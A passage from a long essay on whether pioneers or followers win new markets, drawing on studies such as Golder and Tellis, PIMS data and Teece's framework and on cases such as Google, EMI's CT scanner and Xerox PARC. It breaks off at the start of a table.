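Experience can also keep a leader ahead. If research brings a firm steadily closer to a discovery, with no luck involved, a follower that has fallen far enough behind may as well give up. Gilbert compares the leader to a boat that stays in front by blocking its rivals' wind. A follower can still overtake the leader if luck plays a part. Gilbert describes simulations by Ulrich Doraszelski in which a leader with a large stock of knowledge sometimes cuts its spending and relies on what it already knows, while the follower works harder to catch up.

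Gilbert considers Reinganum's assumption of uncertainty more realistic, and it probably fits most research on fundamentally new products. Gilbert and Newbery's model fits better when the next step is obvious and the main question is who will pay for it, in which case the leader is unlikely to hesitate.

### Thirteen drug brands

Shankar, Carpenter and Krishnamurthi studied how some late entrants outsell pioneers. They examined 13 brands in two categories of prescription drugs, used mostly for chronic illnesses and sold in the United States during the 1970s and 1980s. The data supplier required them to keep the brand names confidential.

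In both categories the second brand to enter overtook the pioneer, arriving about six years after it in one category and about three in the other. Doctors rated these second brands better than the pioneers overall on dosage, effectiveness, side effects and the range of conditions treated. They rated the other nine late entrants no better than the pioneers, and those brands stayed far behind on average.

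| Thousands of prescriptions in the last month of data | Category I | Category II |
|---|---|---|
| Pioneer | 988 | 832 |
| Innovative late entrant | 1,722 | 1,539 |
| Average of the other late entrants | 227 | 268 |

The innovative brand spent more per month on marketing than the pioneer in the first category but less in the second, so heavy marketing does not explain both successes. Its advantage came partly from repeat prescriptions, which it won at a higher rate than any other brand in its category. As its sales grew, the pioneer grew more slowly and the pioneer's marketing became less effective. Growth in the other late brands had no measurable effect on the pioneer, and no rival's growth measurably hurt the innovative brand.

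Gregory Carpenter and Kent Nakamoto had earlier argued that a pioneer benefits by teaching buyers what to want. Shankar and colleagues suggest that a sufficiently new product restarts this learning, and that having defined the original product then hurts the pioneer, which buyers now associate with the old form of the category.

They also estimated how much later a more innovative brand could enter and still reach the same number of potential users. The delay was about 38 months for a brand that doctors saw as 2 percent more innovative than the pioneer, and about 118 months for one they saw as 15 percent more innovative. Each extra percentage point therefore allowed about six more months of delay.

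These estimates rest on only 13 brands. The innovative brands also entered well before the others, so it is hard to separate the effect of being better from that of being second. Doctors rated the brands after they had already succeeded or failed, and a drug's success may have led them to remember it as more novel than it had seemed at first. Because the researchers chose categories in which an innovative brand had overtaken the pioneer, a company cannot use their results to estimate how often such attempts succeed.

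### Google in web search

Google is the best-known technology company to have succeeded as a follower. WebCrawler and Lycos appeared in 1994, AltaVista in 1995, and Google in 1998. By then, the earlier search engines had shown that people wanted to search the web and that a program could index much of it.

Most early search engines ranked pages mainly by the words on them, so site owners could raise their rankings by repeating popular words. Google also counted the links pointing to a page and gave more weight to links from pages that many others linked to. This method worked better as the web grew because there were more links to count. As a later entrant, Google could address a weakness that earlier search engines had exposed.

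The earlier companies had little to keep users from switching. Trying another search engine took seconds and cost nothing, and a person's results did not depend on which engine their friends used. Several of the leaders had also turned their sites into portals with news, email and shopping, and sold advertising to people who stayed there. A search engine that quickly sent visitors to other sites fitted poorly with that business. This conflict is a version of the replacement effect.

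Google was a follower in advertising as well. GoTo.com, later called Overture, began auctioning places in its search results to advertisers in 1998 and charged them for each click. Google adopted auctions with payment per click in 2002, but it ranked advertisements by how often people clicked on them as well as by the bid. Overture sued over its patent, and in 2004 Google gave Yahoo, which by then owned Overture, 2.7 million shares to settle the case. The method went on to earn Google most of its money, far more than the settlement cost.

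### The followers that people forget

The main objection to the case for following is that people remember Google and forget the followers that failed. Cuil, a search engine that former Google employees launched in 2008, claimed a larger index than Google's and closed two years later. Lieberman and Montgomery point out that most firms entering a market eventually fail. In the drug study, nine of the 11 late entrants were ordinary competitors that never threatened the pioneer.

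Readers can also easily confuse the chance that some follower wins with the chance that a particular follower wins. Suppose each market has one pioneer and nine followers, and the pioneer ends up leading a fifth of the markets. A follower then wins in 80 percent of markets, but the average follower wins less than 9 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for the pioneer. Even if each follower spends only 65 percent as much as the pioneer, the average follower still wins less often per dollar spent.

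Supporters of following can reply that failed pioneers are at least as easy to forget as failed followers. Golder and Tellis searched for failed pioneers and found that 47 percent of pioneers had failed. Among followers, an imitator with nothing new to offer is much less likely to succeed than a firm with a better product or an existing sales force. A company can often tell which kind it is, though it may overrate its own product. It can also look at the pioneer's sales and decide not to enter.

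## The view that conditions matter more than order of entry

Samsung led the memory chip industry for at least 13 years, while the first web search engines lost their market to Google within a few years. Some researchers see no point in arguing over which case is typical, because the markets were so different. They try instead to identify the features of a market that let a pioneer keep its lead, so that firms can check for them before deciding when to enter.

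### How fast the technology and the market change

The management professors Fernando Suarez and Gianvito Lanzolla set out a scheme of this kind in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2005. *The role of environmental dynamics in building a first mover advantage theory* (Suarez and Lanzolla, 2007) developed the theory behind it. Suarez and Lanzolla argue that a pioneer's prospects depend heavily on how fast the technology changes and how fast the market grows, and that a single firm can seldom control either. The table shows their predictions for each combination, with their examples as Zawya (2005) summarised them.

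| | Market grows slowly | Market grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| **Technology changes slowly** | A lasting lead is likely (Hoover) | A lasting lead is possible for a firm with strong resources (Sony's Walkman) |
| **Technology changes quickly** | Even a brief advantage is very unlikely, and only a rich firm can survive the wait | The pioneer is highly vulnerable (AT&T in mobile phones, Netscape in web browsers) |

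Hoover began selling an upright vacuum cleaner in 1908, and by 1930 fewer than 5 percent of households had bought one. The company had decades to find customers, and competitors had few new ideas to set their machines apart. Sony launched the Walkman in 1979 with technology that was already mature. Sales reached about 40 million in less than ten years, and Sony still had close to 48 percent of the market a decade after the launch. Suarez and Lanzolla attribute this to Sony's design skills, marketing and brand.

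Where technology changes quickly but customers are slow to buy, a pioneer loses money for years while newcomers keep releasing better versions. Electronic cameras seem to fit this description. Sony demonstrated one in 1981, but digital cameras did not outsell film cameras until the early 2000s.

AT&T is a poor example of a pioneer overwhelmed by fast change, because regulators and courts had more to do with its loss of the cellular business than the pace of technology did. AT&T deployed the first American cellular telephone system in 1977, and Ameritech opened the first commercial service in 1983. Ameritech was created by the break-up of AT&T, which had agreed to give up its local telephone companies to settle an antitrust case. The cellular business went with them.

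### European mobile phones

Market growth should help followers because new customers have no supplier to leave. The number of mobile phone users in the average European country grew by 74 percent in 1999, so if nobody gave up their phone, more than four in ten users at the end of the year were new. In 2008 the number grew by 9 percent, and about one user in 12 was new. A change of technology should also help followers because the pioneer has built its equipment and skills around the old technology.

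Gomez, Lanzolla and Maicas (2016) tested both ideas in *The Role of Industry Dynamics in the Persistence of First Mover Advantages*, which followed 65 mobile operators in 19 European countries from 1998 to 2008. They counted the first operator in each country as the pioneer, or the first two if they entered within six months of each other. The technological change they studied was the move from second-generation (2G) to third-generation (3G) networks. All operators could adopt the same 3G standard, so none gained an exclusive invention from it.

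Their model estimates how much better a pioneer did than a follower, after allowing for each firm's previous result and the number of competitors. Once 3G was available in a country, the pioneer's advantage fell from 4.44 to 1.58 percentage points in profit margin and from 1.39 to 1.27 points in market share. The drop in share was probably larger, because the 1.27 includes a gain that followers also made, and without that gain the advantage falls to about 0.94 points. Both advantages shrank but survived, although UCLA Anderson Review describes them as disappearing when 3G arrived.

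The share figures look small because they cover a single quarter, and a firm keeps most of its share from one quarter to the next. If an advantage of 1.39 points a quarter continued, it would build up to a gap of about 20 points. The actual gap was 26 points in 1999 and 17 in 2008, when pioneers still averaged 41 percent of their markets and followers averaged 24 percent.

Faster market growth reduced pioneers' market-share advantage, as the theory predicted, but had no measurable effect on their profit advantage. Gomez and colleagues suggest that pioneers still had lower costs from experience and could charge more.

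It is less clear how much of the change was due to 3G. Followers' average profit margin was 59 points below the pioneers' in 2000, 17 points below in 2003, when only one operator in the data had launched 3G, and 11 points below in 2008. Followers therefore did most of their catching up before 3G, as they grew out of their start-up losses. The model adjusts for differences between years, but its estimate of 3G's effect may still include some of this earlier progress.

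### Whether customers want variety or quality

A later entrant can often use newer technology to make a better product at a lower cost. Bohlmann, Golder and Mitra (2002), in *Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage*, call this a vintage effect. They conclude that how large it must be to overcome a pioneer's head start depends partly on how much customers' tastes differ.

Suppose 60 of every 100 cider drinkers prefer sweet cider and 40 prefer dry, and each would pay $2 extra for the kind they like. The pioneer makes sweet cider. A follower makes dry cider, to avoid a price war over the same drinkers, and charges the same price. If the follower's newer equipment makes its cider worth $1 more to everyone, it gets only the 40 who like dry, because the others would give up $2 to gain $1. If the improvement is worth $3, the follower gets all 100. The pioneer benefits from taking the more popular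 variety only while differences in taste matter more to drinkers than differences in quality.

Bohlmann and colleagues checked their model against data on vintage effects in 36 product categories and on what customers valued in 12 of them. Pioneers did better in categories where variety was more important to customers and worse where quality was more important. They also had lower market shares and failed more often in categories with large vintage effects. The finding about customers' tastes is less certain because it rests on only 12 categories.

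### Teece's three questions

Berkeley economist David Teece asked in a 1986 article why the firm that introduces a successful product so often makes less money from it than others do. He bases his answer on three questions in *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of the article.

The first condition is whether competitors can copy the product. Appropriability is tight when the law or the technology makes copying hard, as with the secret formula for Coca-Cola syrup, and loose when copying is easy. Tight appropriability gives an innovator time to correct a bad design or build a sales force, but Teece considers it the exception.

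The second question is whether a dominant design has emerged. Until one does, firms compete with different designs, and a follower that modifies the pioneer's product may arrive at the design that becomes standard. De Havilland put its Comet jet airliner into production with technical and commercial flaws, then could not switch to the kind of design that made Boeing successful. Teece advises innovators whose products are easy to copy to keep the design open and stay close to their users. This approach is practical where prototypes are cheap but hardly possible with airliners.

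Other researchers have used the dominant design to work out when a firm should enter. *Entry Timing Strategies* (Fosfuri, Lanzolla and Suarez, 2013) cites research by Clayton Christensen and colleagues, who found that firms were more likely to survive if they entered in the three years before a dominant design emerged. Suarez, Stine Grodal and Aleksis Gotsopoulos argued in 2015 that firms gain an advantage more reliably by entering during a window of opportunity than by going first. The window opens when people settle on a name for the new kind of product and closes when a dominant design emerges. A firm may not recognise either moment until later, so the advice is easier to apply to past cases than to a current decision.

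Teece's third question is who owns the complementary assets. Some are generic, such as a factory that can make any brand of running shoe, and an innovator can easily hire them. Others are specialised, such as a sales force that hospitals already trust. These assets matter little while firms are still experimenting with designs. Once one design becomes standard and firms compete on price, whoever controls the specialised assets can demand much of the profit. For example, when heart pacemakers became easy to imitate, success depended on access to specialised marketing.

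In *Appropriating the Returns from Innovation*, Ceccagnoli and Rothaermel (2008) use Teece's first and third questions to predict who gets most of the value from an innovation.

| | Generic complementary assets | Specialised complementary assets |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to copy** | Customers (simple toys) | Owners of the assets (CT scanners) |
| **Hard to copy** | The innovator (chip designers that hire outside factories) | The innovator and the owners share it (biotechnology and drug companies) |

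Complements that nobody can yet supply can also hold an innovator back. In a 2010 study of companies that made chip-printing machines, Ron Adner and Rahul Kapoor found that when the masks or coatings used with a machine were late, the leader had a finished machine that customers could not use properly, and followers caught up while it waited. When the difficulty was with a component inside the machine, such as the lens, the firm that solved it first gained time, because followers had to solve the same problem before they could sell anything.

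### EMI's CT scanner

EMI was a British company best known for records, but it also had an electronics business. Its engineer Godfrey Hounsfield developed the CT scanner, which takes X-ray readings from many angles and uses a computer to turn them into an image of a slice through the body. *How CT happened* (Schulz, Stein and Pelc, 2021) reports that it took about £69,000 in funding to reach the first scan of a live patient, in October 1971. When EMI showed the scanner in Chicago the following year, buyers paid non-refundable deposits of $100,000.

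EMI entered the American CT scanner market in 1973. Mitchell (1991) reports in *Playing leap-frog with Elephants* that American hospitals had about 1,000 scanners from various makers by the end of 1977. EMI lost its lead for good the next year and had left the business by its eighth year in the United States. In 1979, Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize for inventing the scanner, and the collapse of the scanner business forced EMI to accept a takeover.

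On Teece's first question, the scanner was easy to copy. It combined known X-ray and computing techniques in a new way, and General Electric, one of the first customers, could study the machine it had bought. EMI had patents, but Mitchell writes that most competitors ignored them, hoping that courts would reject them or that EMI would settle.

No dominant design had emerged either. Four generations of scanner appeared in five years, and new competitors introduced the last three. The first generation took about five minutes to scan a patient, and the third took about five seconds. EMI kept up at first, losing the American lead to Technicare, a maker of nuclear imaging equipment, in 1976 but winning it back in 1977 with its own second-generation scanner. Then its British engineers wanted to keep improving that machine, which was cheaper, while its American staff worked on faster ones. EMI's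 final model reached a hospital in March 1979, and the company sold only 43 before it gave up. The design was sound enough for Toshiba to install more than 400 scanners based on the same idea.

Other firms owned the complementary assets. Hospitals needed training and quick repairs, and most radiologists had long dealt with the established X-ray companies. At the end of 1974, EMI had five sales and service staff in the United States, while General Electric had the country's largest direct sales network in radiology. EMI also had a manufacturing backlog of more than a year. Technicare overtook EMI again in 1978, and General Electric soon passed Technicare.

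General Electric won with a third-generation scanner that was much faster than EMI's, though the case is often told as one of imitation. Newer technology was not enough by itself. Varian, an electronics company, and Searle, a drug company with a nuclear imaging business, also sold third-generation scanners, and both had left the market by the end of 1978. This comparison supports Teece's emphasis on sales and service, although Varian's scanner also had technical problems.

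New American rules on buying expensive medical equipment also hurt EMI by shrinking the market from 1977, and Prospect's *Scanner in the works* reports that the company's medical business had no full-time head for some time.

Teece thinks EMI should have formed a partnership with an established company such as Siemens, and Ceccagnoli and Rothaermel think it should have licensed the scanner to General Electric. EMI did license Toshiba to manufacture its scanner in Japan, and by early 1978 Toshiba was developing its own scanner from the licensed design. An innovator with weak patents may earn something from a licence, but the licensee may use what it learns to compete with the innovator.

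### Could these theories be wrong?

EMI's defeat fits all of these theories, so it cannot be used to choose between them. The technology and the market both changed quickly, customers cared about image quality, and competitors owned the sales networks.

Samsung's long lead in memory chips points to a different problem, which is that Suarez and Lanzolla's scheme can classify the same market in more than one way. New generations of memory chip arrived every three to five years, so the scheme seems to predict that a pioneer would struggle. But Suarez and Lanzolla treat computer processors as a technology that improves gradually. If memory chips were classified the same way, the scheme would predict that a firm with Samsung's resources might well stay ahead. If people can classify a market after they know who won, they can make the scheme fit any result.

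Adding conditions makes this problem worse. Six yes-or-no conditions produce 64 combinations, more than the 36 product categories that Bohlmann and colleagues studied, so almost every market is a special case. Even Suarez and Lanzolla, writing with Andrea Fosfuri, concede that the field has no general theory that people can use with reasonable confidence in different situations.

Some of the predictions have nevertheless been tested against data that could have contradicted them. Gomez and colleagues tested Suarez and Lanzolla's theory on firms that had not inspired it, and the prediction about market growth and profit failed. The failure shows that the theory is falsifiable, which is a strength. The test covered one industry and was not fully independent, since Lanzolla worked on both the theory and the test. Fosfuri and colleagues also cite a 2007 study, co-written by Fosfuri, that found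 no first-mover advantage in security software, where change was rapid.

Teece's framework grew out of case histories, so those cases cannot also be used to test it. American television manufacturing provides better evidence. Steven Klepper and Kenneth Simons found that firms that had made radios survived longer than other entrants, as one would expect if existing skills and assets matter. But the larger and more experienced radio makers also entered earlier than other firms, so timing may have contributed to their survival. A study of hard disk makers better separates the effects of timing from those of skills and assets. It found that early entry helped only firms with strong technology, and that technologically weak pioneers survived less often than other firms, even late entrants.

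All of these studies covered markets whose winners were already known, though Teece came close to a forecast about personal computers. He suggested that IBM "may have irreversibly eclipsed Apple" by the end of 1984, but IBM left the business about 20 years later and Apple is still in it.

### Conditions to check against a case

Four conditions that favour followers recur in this research. Answering the questions below using only what was known before the winner emerged helps avoid fitting the answers to the result. Each "no" counts in the pioneer's favour. Nobody has established how much weight each condition deserves. The evidence is probably strongest for technological change, which several studies of different industries agree makes an early lead hard to keep.

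| Condition | Question | EMI's scanner | Samsung's memory chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy copying | Can a competitor match the product before the pioneer has made a good return on it? | Yes | No: Samsung earned high margins before rivals arrived |
| Complements held by others | Do rivals own something the pioneer needs and cannot quickly build or hire? | Yes: sales and service networks | No: Samsung had its own factories |
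| Low switching costs | Can most buyers choose a rival at little cost, including those who have not bought yet? | Yes: most hospitals were buying their first scanner | Yes: other firms made compatible chips |
| Frequent technological change | Do new generations arrive every few years, and do other firms introduce them? | Yes | Only in part: Samsung was often first with the new generation |

The last question has two parts because frequent change can hurt or help a pioneer. Other companies had a chance to overtake EMI with each new generation of scanner, while Samsung could charge high prices for a time whenever it introduced a new generation of memory chip.

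## What the data show once failed pioneers are counted

Market conditions help explain why Samsung kept its lead and EMI lost its own, but not how often pioneers win across markets. Until the early 1990s, researchers relied mostly on two databases to answer that question, and both left out firms and brands that had disappeared.

### The evidence for pioneers

In the PIMS (Profit Impact of Market Strategies) database, managers supplied figures on their own business units and described each unit as one of the pioneers of its market, an early follower or a late entrant. Robinson, Kalyanaram and Urban (1994), in *First-Mover Advantages from Pioneering New Markets*, report the average market shares of 371 mature consumer goods businesses and 1,209 industrial ones.

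| Average market share | Consumer goods | Industrial goods |
|---|---|---|
| Pioneers | 29% | 29% |
| Early followers | 17% | 21% |
| Late entrants | 12% | 15% |

More than 80 percent of the consumer goods pioneers had been in their markets for at least 20 years, so their large market shares were not just those that any firm has before competitors arrive.

Much of pioneers' advantage seems to come from what they do with their extra time. Golder and Tellis point out that once the original researchers controlled for product quality, price, advertising and the number of competitors, pioneering itself had no measurable effect on market share in consumer goods. Going first can still help, because an early start may be why a pioneer has a better product or a wider range. Robinson and colleagues consider a broad product line the most general source of pioneers' larger shares.

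Glen Urban and three co-authors published the other main study in 1986. They examined 129 brands in 36 categories of packaged goods, such as chewing gum and fabric softener, and compared each later brand's share with the pioneer's. If the brands were equally well positioned and spent the same on advertising, the second to enter would get 71 percent of the pioneer's share, the third 58 percent and the fourth 51 percent. These figures are very close to a simple rule:

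share of the nth brand ÷ share of the pioneer ≈ 1/√n

The rule gives the second, third and fourth brands 71, 58 and 50 percent of the pioneer's share. In a market with three brands, the pioneer therefore has 1 ÷ (1 + 0.71 + 0.58), or about 44 percent of the market, the second brand has 31 percent and the third has 25 percent. To match the pioneer's share through advertising alone, the second brand would have to keep spending 3.4 times as much on it as the pioneer.

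Urban and Kalyanaram, in *Dynamic Effects of the Order of Entry on Market Share*, found a slightly smaller penalty for late entry in eight newer categories, including microwave popcorn and wine coolers. They estimate that the second brand gets 76 percent of the pioneer's share, and that the pioneer gets about 42 percent of a three-brand market. They left out two late entrants whose sales had fallen to almost nothing, so in this case the omission made following look better than it was.

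### Searching for the forgotten pioneers

A survey of existing businesses misses the firms that have closed. It also relies on an employee to know who entered the market first, perhaps decades earlier, and people at a dominant firm may come to believe that their firm did. In PIMS, 52 percent of businesses called themselves pioneers, including direct competitors in the same category.

Golder and Tellis turned to old publications instead, drawing on 450 articles and 125 books. They preferred accounts written close to the events by people with no stake in them. To show why this matters, they quote a 1960s financial magazine that called Howard Johnson's a pioneer in restaurant franchising and a fabulous success. Most readers today, given that description without the name, would guess McDonald's.

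They started with a sample of 17 fairly recent consumer products. The results surprised them, so they added two samples that should have favoured pioneers. One covered 12 categories from a list of brands that had led their markets in 1923, most of which still led in 1983. The other covered seven categories with a famous pioneer, such as Xerox or Polaroid.

| | Categories | Pioneers that failed | Pioneers' average share | Pioneers still leading |
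|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent consumer products | 17 | 53% | 6% | 6% |
| Long-lasting leaders | 12 | 50% | 10% | 8% |
| Famous pioneers | 7 | 29% | 21% | 29% |
| **All** | **36** | **47%** | **10%** | **11%** |
| Durable goods | 18 | 67% | 7% | 11% |
| Non-durable goods | 18 | 28% | 13% | 11% |

Researchers had cited the 1923 list as evidence that pioneers have an advantage, but in the 12 categories that Golder and Tellis could trace, Crisco shortening was the only leader that had been first. The others had taken the lead from an earlier entrant and then kept it for decades.

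Pioneers of durable goods, such as video recorders and dishwashers, failed more than twice as often as pioneers of goods that people use up and buy again. Golder and Tellis attribute this to faster technological change in durables. Yet two out of 18 pioneers in each group still led their markets.

### How much the missing failures matter

Of the 36 pioneers, 17 had failed and 19 had survived. The survivors had an average share of 19 percent. If each failed pioneer counts as having no share, the average for all of them is

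(19 × 19% + 17 × 0%) ÷ 36 ≈ 10%

A researcher who looked only at survivors would therefore have reported nearly double the pioneers' true average of 10 percent. The PIMS average for pioneers was higher still, at 29 percent, so leaving out failures explains only about half of the gap between the PIMS figure and the true average. The other half remains even when only survivors are compared.

Golder and Tellis suspect that the databases wrongly list early leaders as pioneers. In their own data, early leaders, the firms that led when sales began to grow quickly, had an average market share of 28 percent, almost exactly what PIMS reported for pioneers. Only 8 percent of early leaders had failed, and 53 percent still led. On average, they had entered 13 years after the pioneer, or five years after in categories that began after the Second World War.

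Golder and Tellis credit the early leaders' success to their willingness to spend heavily on building the market. But comparing them with pioneers is unfair to the pioneers, because a firm counts as a pioneer from its first sale and as an early leader only after it has won the largest market share. A company can choose when to enter and how much to spend, but not whether it becomes the early leader.

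### Was Xerox a pioneer?

Golder and Tellis classed Xerox as a follower because other firms were already selling copying machines. They quote a 1959 *Business Week* article that reported about 30 manufacturers in the business, including Eastman Kodak. Lieberman and Montgomery object that Xerox pioneered a different market, for plain-paper copiers.

Robinson and colleagues explain this objection using the Xerox 914. Earlier copiers needed coated paper, and each copy was a nuisance to make and cost 19 to 25 cents. The 914 copied onto ordinary paper for about 5 cents a page. Offices began copying things they would never have copied before, on a scale that even industry experts had not foreseen. Reporters writing in 1959 could not have known that a new market was beginning, which is a weakness of relying on what people wrote at the time.

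Robinson and colleagues reclassified the leaders of seven other categories in the same way. They counted Miller Lite as the pioneer of light beer, for example, and Pampers as the pioneer of disposable diapers for home use. These changes raise the number of pioneers still leading from 4 to 12 out of 36, or from 11 to 33 percent. Robinson and Urban had a stake in the result, since each had led one of the studies that Golder and Tellis criticised.

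Some of the changes are reasonable. Golder and Tellis's pioneer in light beer, Trommer's Red Letter, came from a small Brooklyn brewer and was on sale for about six weeks. Others are harder to accept. Robinson and colleagues found no references to the Star safety razor, which Golder and Tellis date to 1876, and made Gillette the pioneer because people widely recognise it as such, though historical research is meant to correct that kind of reputation.

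They also require a pioneer to reach a competitive scale, such as national distribution in a national market. Under this rule, a start-up that runs out of money before then counts as never having entered the market, rather than as a failed pioneer. The rule keeps trivial experiments out of the data, but it also excludes many of the failures that worry anyone thinking of going first.

Xerox is a useful example of a follower for a company deciding whether to enter a business with 30 competitors, and of a pioneer for a company deciding whether to be first with an untried technology. But if every much better product counted as a new market, categories would become so narrow that no pioneer could lose, a problem Golder and Tellis warn about.

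### Do pioneers fail more often than followers?

Most new businesses are risky, and Golder and Tellis give no failure rate for ordinary followers to compare with the pioneers' 47 percent. In 2002, Robinson and Sungwook Min made that comparison for industrial goods, using 167 businesses that had been first in their markets and 267 early followers. They found that 66 percent of the pioneers survived for at least ten years, against 48 percent of the followers. They concluded that the time pioneers had to themselves, together with the advantages of being first, generally outweighed the extra uncertainty of pioneering.

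Surveys of survivors exaggerate every group's success, but they favour pioneers over followers only if pioneers fail more often. As a rough illustration, multiplying the PIMS market shares for industrial goods by Robinson and Min's survival rates, again counting failures as zero, gives pioneers an average share of 19 percent (29 × 0.66) and early followers 10 percent (21 × 0.48). Both averages are lower than before, but the pioneers' is now 1.9 times the followers', up from 1.4. The two sets of businesses are not the same, so the exact figures mean little, but they show that counting failures can strengthen the case for pioneers.

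Being first to enter a market does not always help. Amihai Glazer studied newspapers in Iowa from 1836 to 1976 and found that the first paper outlived the second in markets that proved successful. When he included all markets, the difference disappeared. Publishers could not have counted on the advantage seen in successful markets, because they could not know beforehand which markets would succeed.

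How new the product is also matters. *Order of market entry and survival risk*, a Purdue University doctoral dissertation, compares industrial goods that improved on existing products with goods that were really new. Pioneers survived significantly more often than early followers when the product was an improvement, but not when it was really new. The comparison for really new products covered only 55 pioneers and 101 followers, so it could have missed a modest difference. In medical imaging, where EMI lost its lead in CT scanners, firms that entered later survived longer.

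### Market share and profit tell different stories

VanderWerf and Mahon (1997), in *Meta-Analysis of the Impact of Research Methods on Findings of First-Mover Advantage*, examined whether the methods used in statistical tests affected how often those tests found an advantage. Tests that measured success by market share were much more likely to find one than tests that used profit or survival. Tests that selected individual industries to study or ignored the strength of competing firms were also much more likely to find one. The data suggested that tests using none of the practices critics had questioned would find an advantage no more often than expected by chance.

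VanderWerf and Mahon, however, found little sign that leaving out failed firms affected the results. This does not necessarily contradict Golder and Tellis, who showed that missing failures inflate pioneers' average share. VanderWerf and Mahon asked whether a test found pioneers ahead of later entrants, and that result need not change if failures are missing from both groups.

Order of entry has much less to do with profit than with market share. In the PIMS data, it explains 18 percent of the variation in market share for consumer goods, but only 2 to 3 percent of the variation in profitability for either consumer or industrial goods.

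Older pioneers still have higher average profits than later entrants. According to Robinson and colleagues, pioneers lost more than followers in their first four years, with returns on investment of minus 23 percent and minus 17 percent respectively. In mature consumer goods businesses, pioneers earned 25 percent, early followers 19 percent and late entrants 16 percent. Robinson and colleagues advise caution because these averages do not adjust for other differences between the firms.

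Boulding and Christen (2003), in *Sustainable Pioneering Advantage?*, also used PIMS data but adjusted for the fact that firms choose when to enter, and found almost the opposite. Pioneers had higher profits than later entrants for about the first 12 to 14 years, depending on the sample and the measure of profit, and lower profits after that. Customers favoured the pioneers, as earlier studies had found, but in the long run the pioneers' higher costs outweighed this benefit. Pioneers could keep a profit advantage if they had patent protection and a strong market position, and if customers learned little about the alternatives.

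Pioneering can be the right choice even if it leaves a firm at a lasting disadvantage after 14 years, because early profits are worth more than late ones. Suppose that for 13 years a pioneer earns $1 million a year more than it would have earned as a follower, and then earns $1 million a year less forever. At an interest rate of 10 percent, the gains are worth about $7.1 million at the start and the losses about $2.9 million, so the firm is about $4.2 million better off for having gone first. If the later losses were two and a half times as large, following would have been slightly better.

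### When stronger firms choose to go first

Boulding and Christen had to adjust for firms' choices because firms do not enter markets in random order. As with Samsung, the skills that let a firm go first may also help it succeed whenever it enters. A researcher who compares such a firm with a weaker follower would wrongly credit some of its success to timing. Economists call this problem endogeneity, meaning that order of entry, the supposed cause, depends on factors that also affect success.

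Cirik and Makadok (2023), in *First-Mover Advantages Versus First-Mover Benefits*, propose separate names for two quantities that researchers often confuse. A first-mover advantage is the gap between what the pioneer achieves and what the follower achieves. A first-mover benefit is the gap between what the pioneer achieves and what it would have achieved as a follower.

Suppose a strong firm and a weak firm are about to enter a market, with these possible profits in millions of dollars:

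| | If it goes first | If it follows |
|---|---|---|
| Strong firm | 30 | 25 |
| Weak firm | 15 | 10 |

Going first is worth $5 million to either firm, so the benefit is 5 in every case. If the strong firm goes first, it earns 30 while the weak one earns 10, and the advantage is 20. If the weak firm goes first, perhaps because the strong one prefers to wait, it earns 15 against 25, and the pioneer seems to suffer a disadvantage of 10. In general,

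advantage = benefit + (pioneer's profit had it followed − follower's actual profit)

The part in brackets, which has nothing to do with timing, is 15 when the strong firm leads and −15 when the weak firm does.

Cirik and Makadok want to compare entering a market first with entering it second for the same firm, which is usually impossible to observe because a firm cannot do both. They therefore built an economic model to predict how misleading the observed advantage will be when firms differ in resources and in what they know.

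Studies that try to correct for endogeneity differ on whether it makes the advantage of early entry look larger or smaller than it is. VanderWerf and Mahon's finding about competitive strength suggests that some of the apparent advantage comes from firms' strength rather than their early entry. But when Kalyanaram and Urban allowed for firms' skills and resources in packaged goods, the penalty for entering late grew. *Addressing endogeneity in the relationship between early entry and performance* also reports a larger advantage after correction, for multinational companies that entered economies moving away from central planning. This may be because strong companies often wait to enter, as the case for fast following would predict.

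A Washington State lottery came close to the right experiment by randomising the order in which cannabis retailers entered local markets, so luck rather than skill decided who went first. *Three Essays on Entry Timing*, another Purdue dissertation, finds that the pioneers gained an advantage that lasted only four quarters. This is some of the cleanest evidence that timing matters by itself, but the shops had no proprietary technology to protect. A firm with a patent or a strong network effect might keep its advantage for much longer.

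### What is left of the pioneer's advantage

The most robust finding is that surviving pioneers have larger market shares than later entrants. Researchers have found this in packaged goods, industrial goods, prescription drugs and, as Makadok's earlier study showed, money market funds. The advantage shrinks over time. In a model that Robinson and colleagues describe, the second and third brands enter five and 20 years after the pioneer. When the market is 25 years old, the predicted shares are 41, 36 and 24 percent. Eventually they become nearly equal, at 36, 33 and 31 percent.

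Pioneers usually do not end up leading their markets. Even after Robinson and colleagues' generous reclassification, they led only a third of the categories. That would still be a good record if each pioneer had faced nine followers, as in the earlier example, because the average firm would then lead 10 percent of the time. Golder and Tellis's original figure of 11 percent would be barely better than that average.

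Researchers have not settled whether pioneering raises profits over a firm's whole life. Lieberman told UCLA Anderson Review in 2026 that first movers do not do well on balance, and that research still does not properly account for the ones that failed. His view is too pessimistic for industrial goods, given Robinson and Min's results, but he has a good point about uncounted failures. Golder and Tellis studied only well-established categories, so even their 47 percent failure rate leaves out the pioneers of products that never caught on.

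Pioneers' failures are especially relevant to technology firms. Pioneers were least likely to survive in durable goods and medical imaging, where products changed quickly, and they had no clear survival advantage in really new industrial products. They did best in cigarettes, drugs and packaged goods, which people buy repeatedly and often out of habit.

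## Whether inventors can keep what they invent: Xerox PARC

Research on pioneers usually starts with the first sale, so it misses companies that invent something important and leave others to sell it. Xerox is the best-known example. In 1970 the company, already rich from plain-paper copiers, opened the Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) in California. By the mid-1970s the researchers there used networked personal computers and laser printers every day, which most offices would not have for another ten years. Xerox made a great deal of money from laser printing and deliberately let some of the other inventions go, although the popular story is that it ignored these inventions and Apple took them.

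### What PARC built

The Alto was a computer for one person, at a time when most computer users shared a large machine. Chuck Thacker and Ed McCreight began building it in November 1972 and had it running by April 1973, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Xerox Parc's Engineers on How They Invented the Future* (1985). Software could control every dot on the screen, so the Alto could show pictures and different typefaces. Users pointed at things with a mouse. Diana Merry programmed the first overlapping windows on it in 1973. By the end of 1976, about 200 Altos were in daily use.

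Ethernet connected the Altos by cable. A computer waited until the cable was free, then sent its message in a packet labelled with the recipient's address. If two messages collided, each sender waited for a random interval and tried again. The network also carried documents to the first laser printer, which drew each page with a laser on the drum of a copier.

PARC had itself borrowed a good deal from elsewhere. Doug Engelbart had invented the mouse at SRI, a nearby research institute. On-screen windows went back to a 1960s program from MIT, and Ethernet drew on a radio network at the University of Hawaii. Gary Starkweather brought the idea of the laser printer from another Xerox laboratory, in New York State.

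| Invention | Working at PARC | Xerox's own product | Others who profited |
|---|---|---|---|
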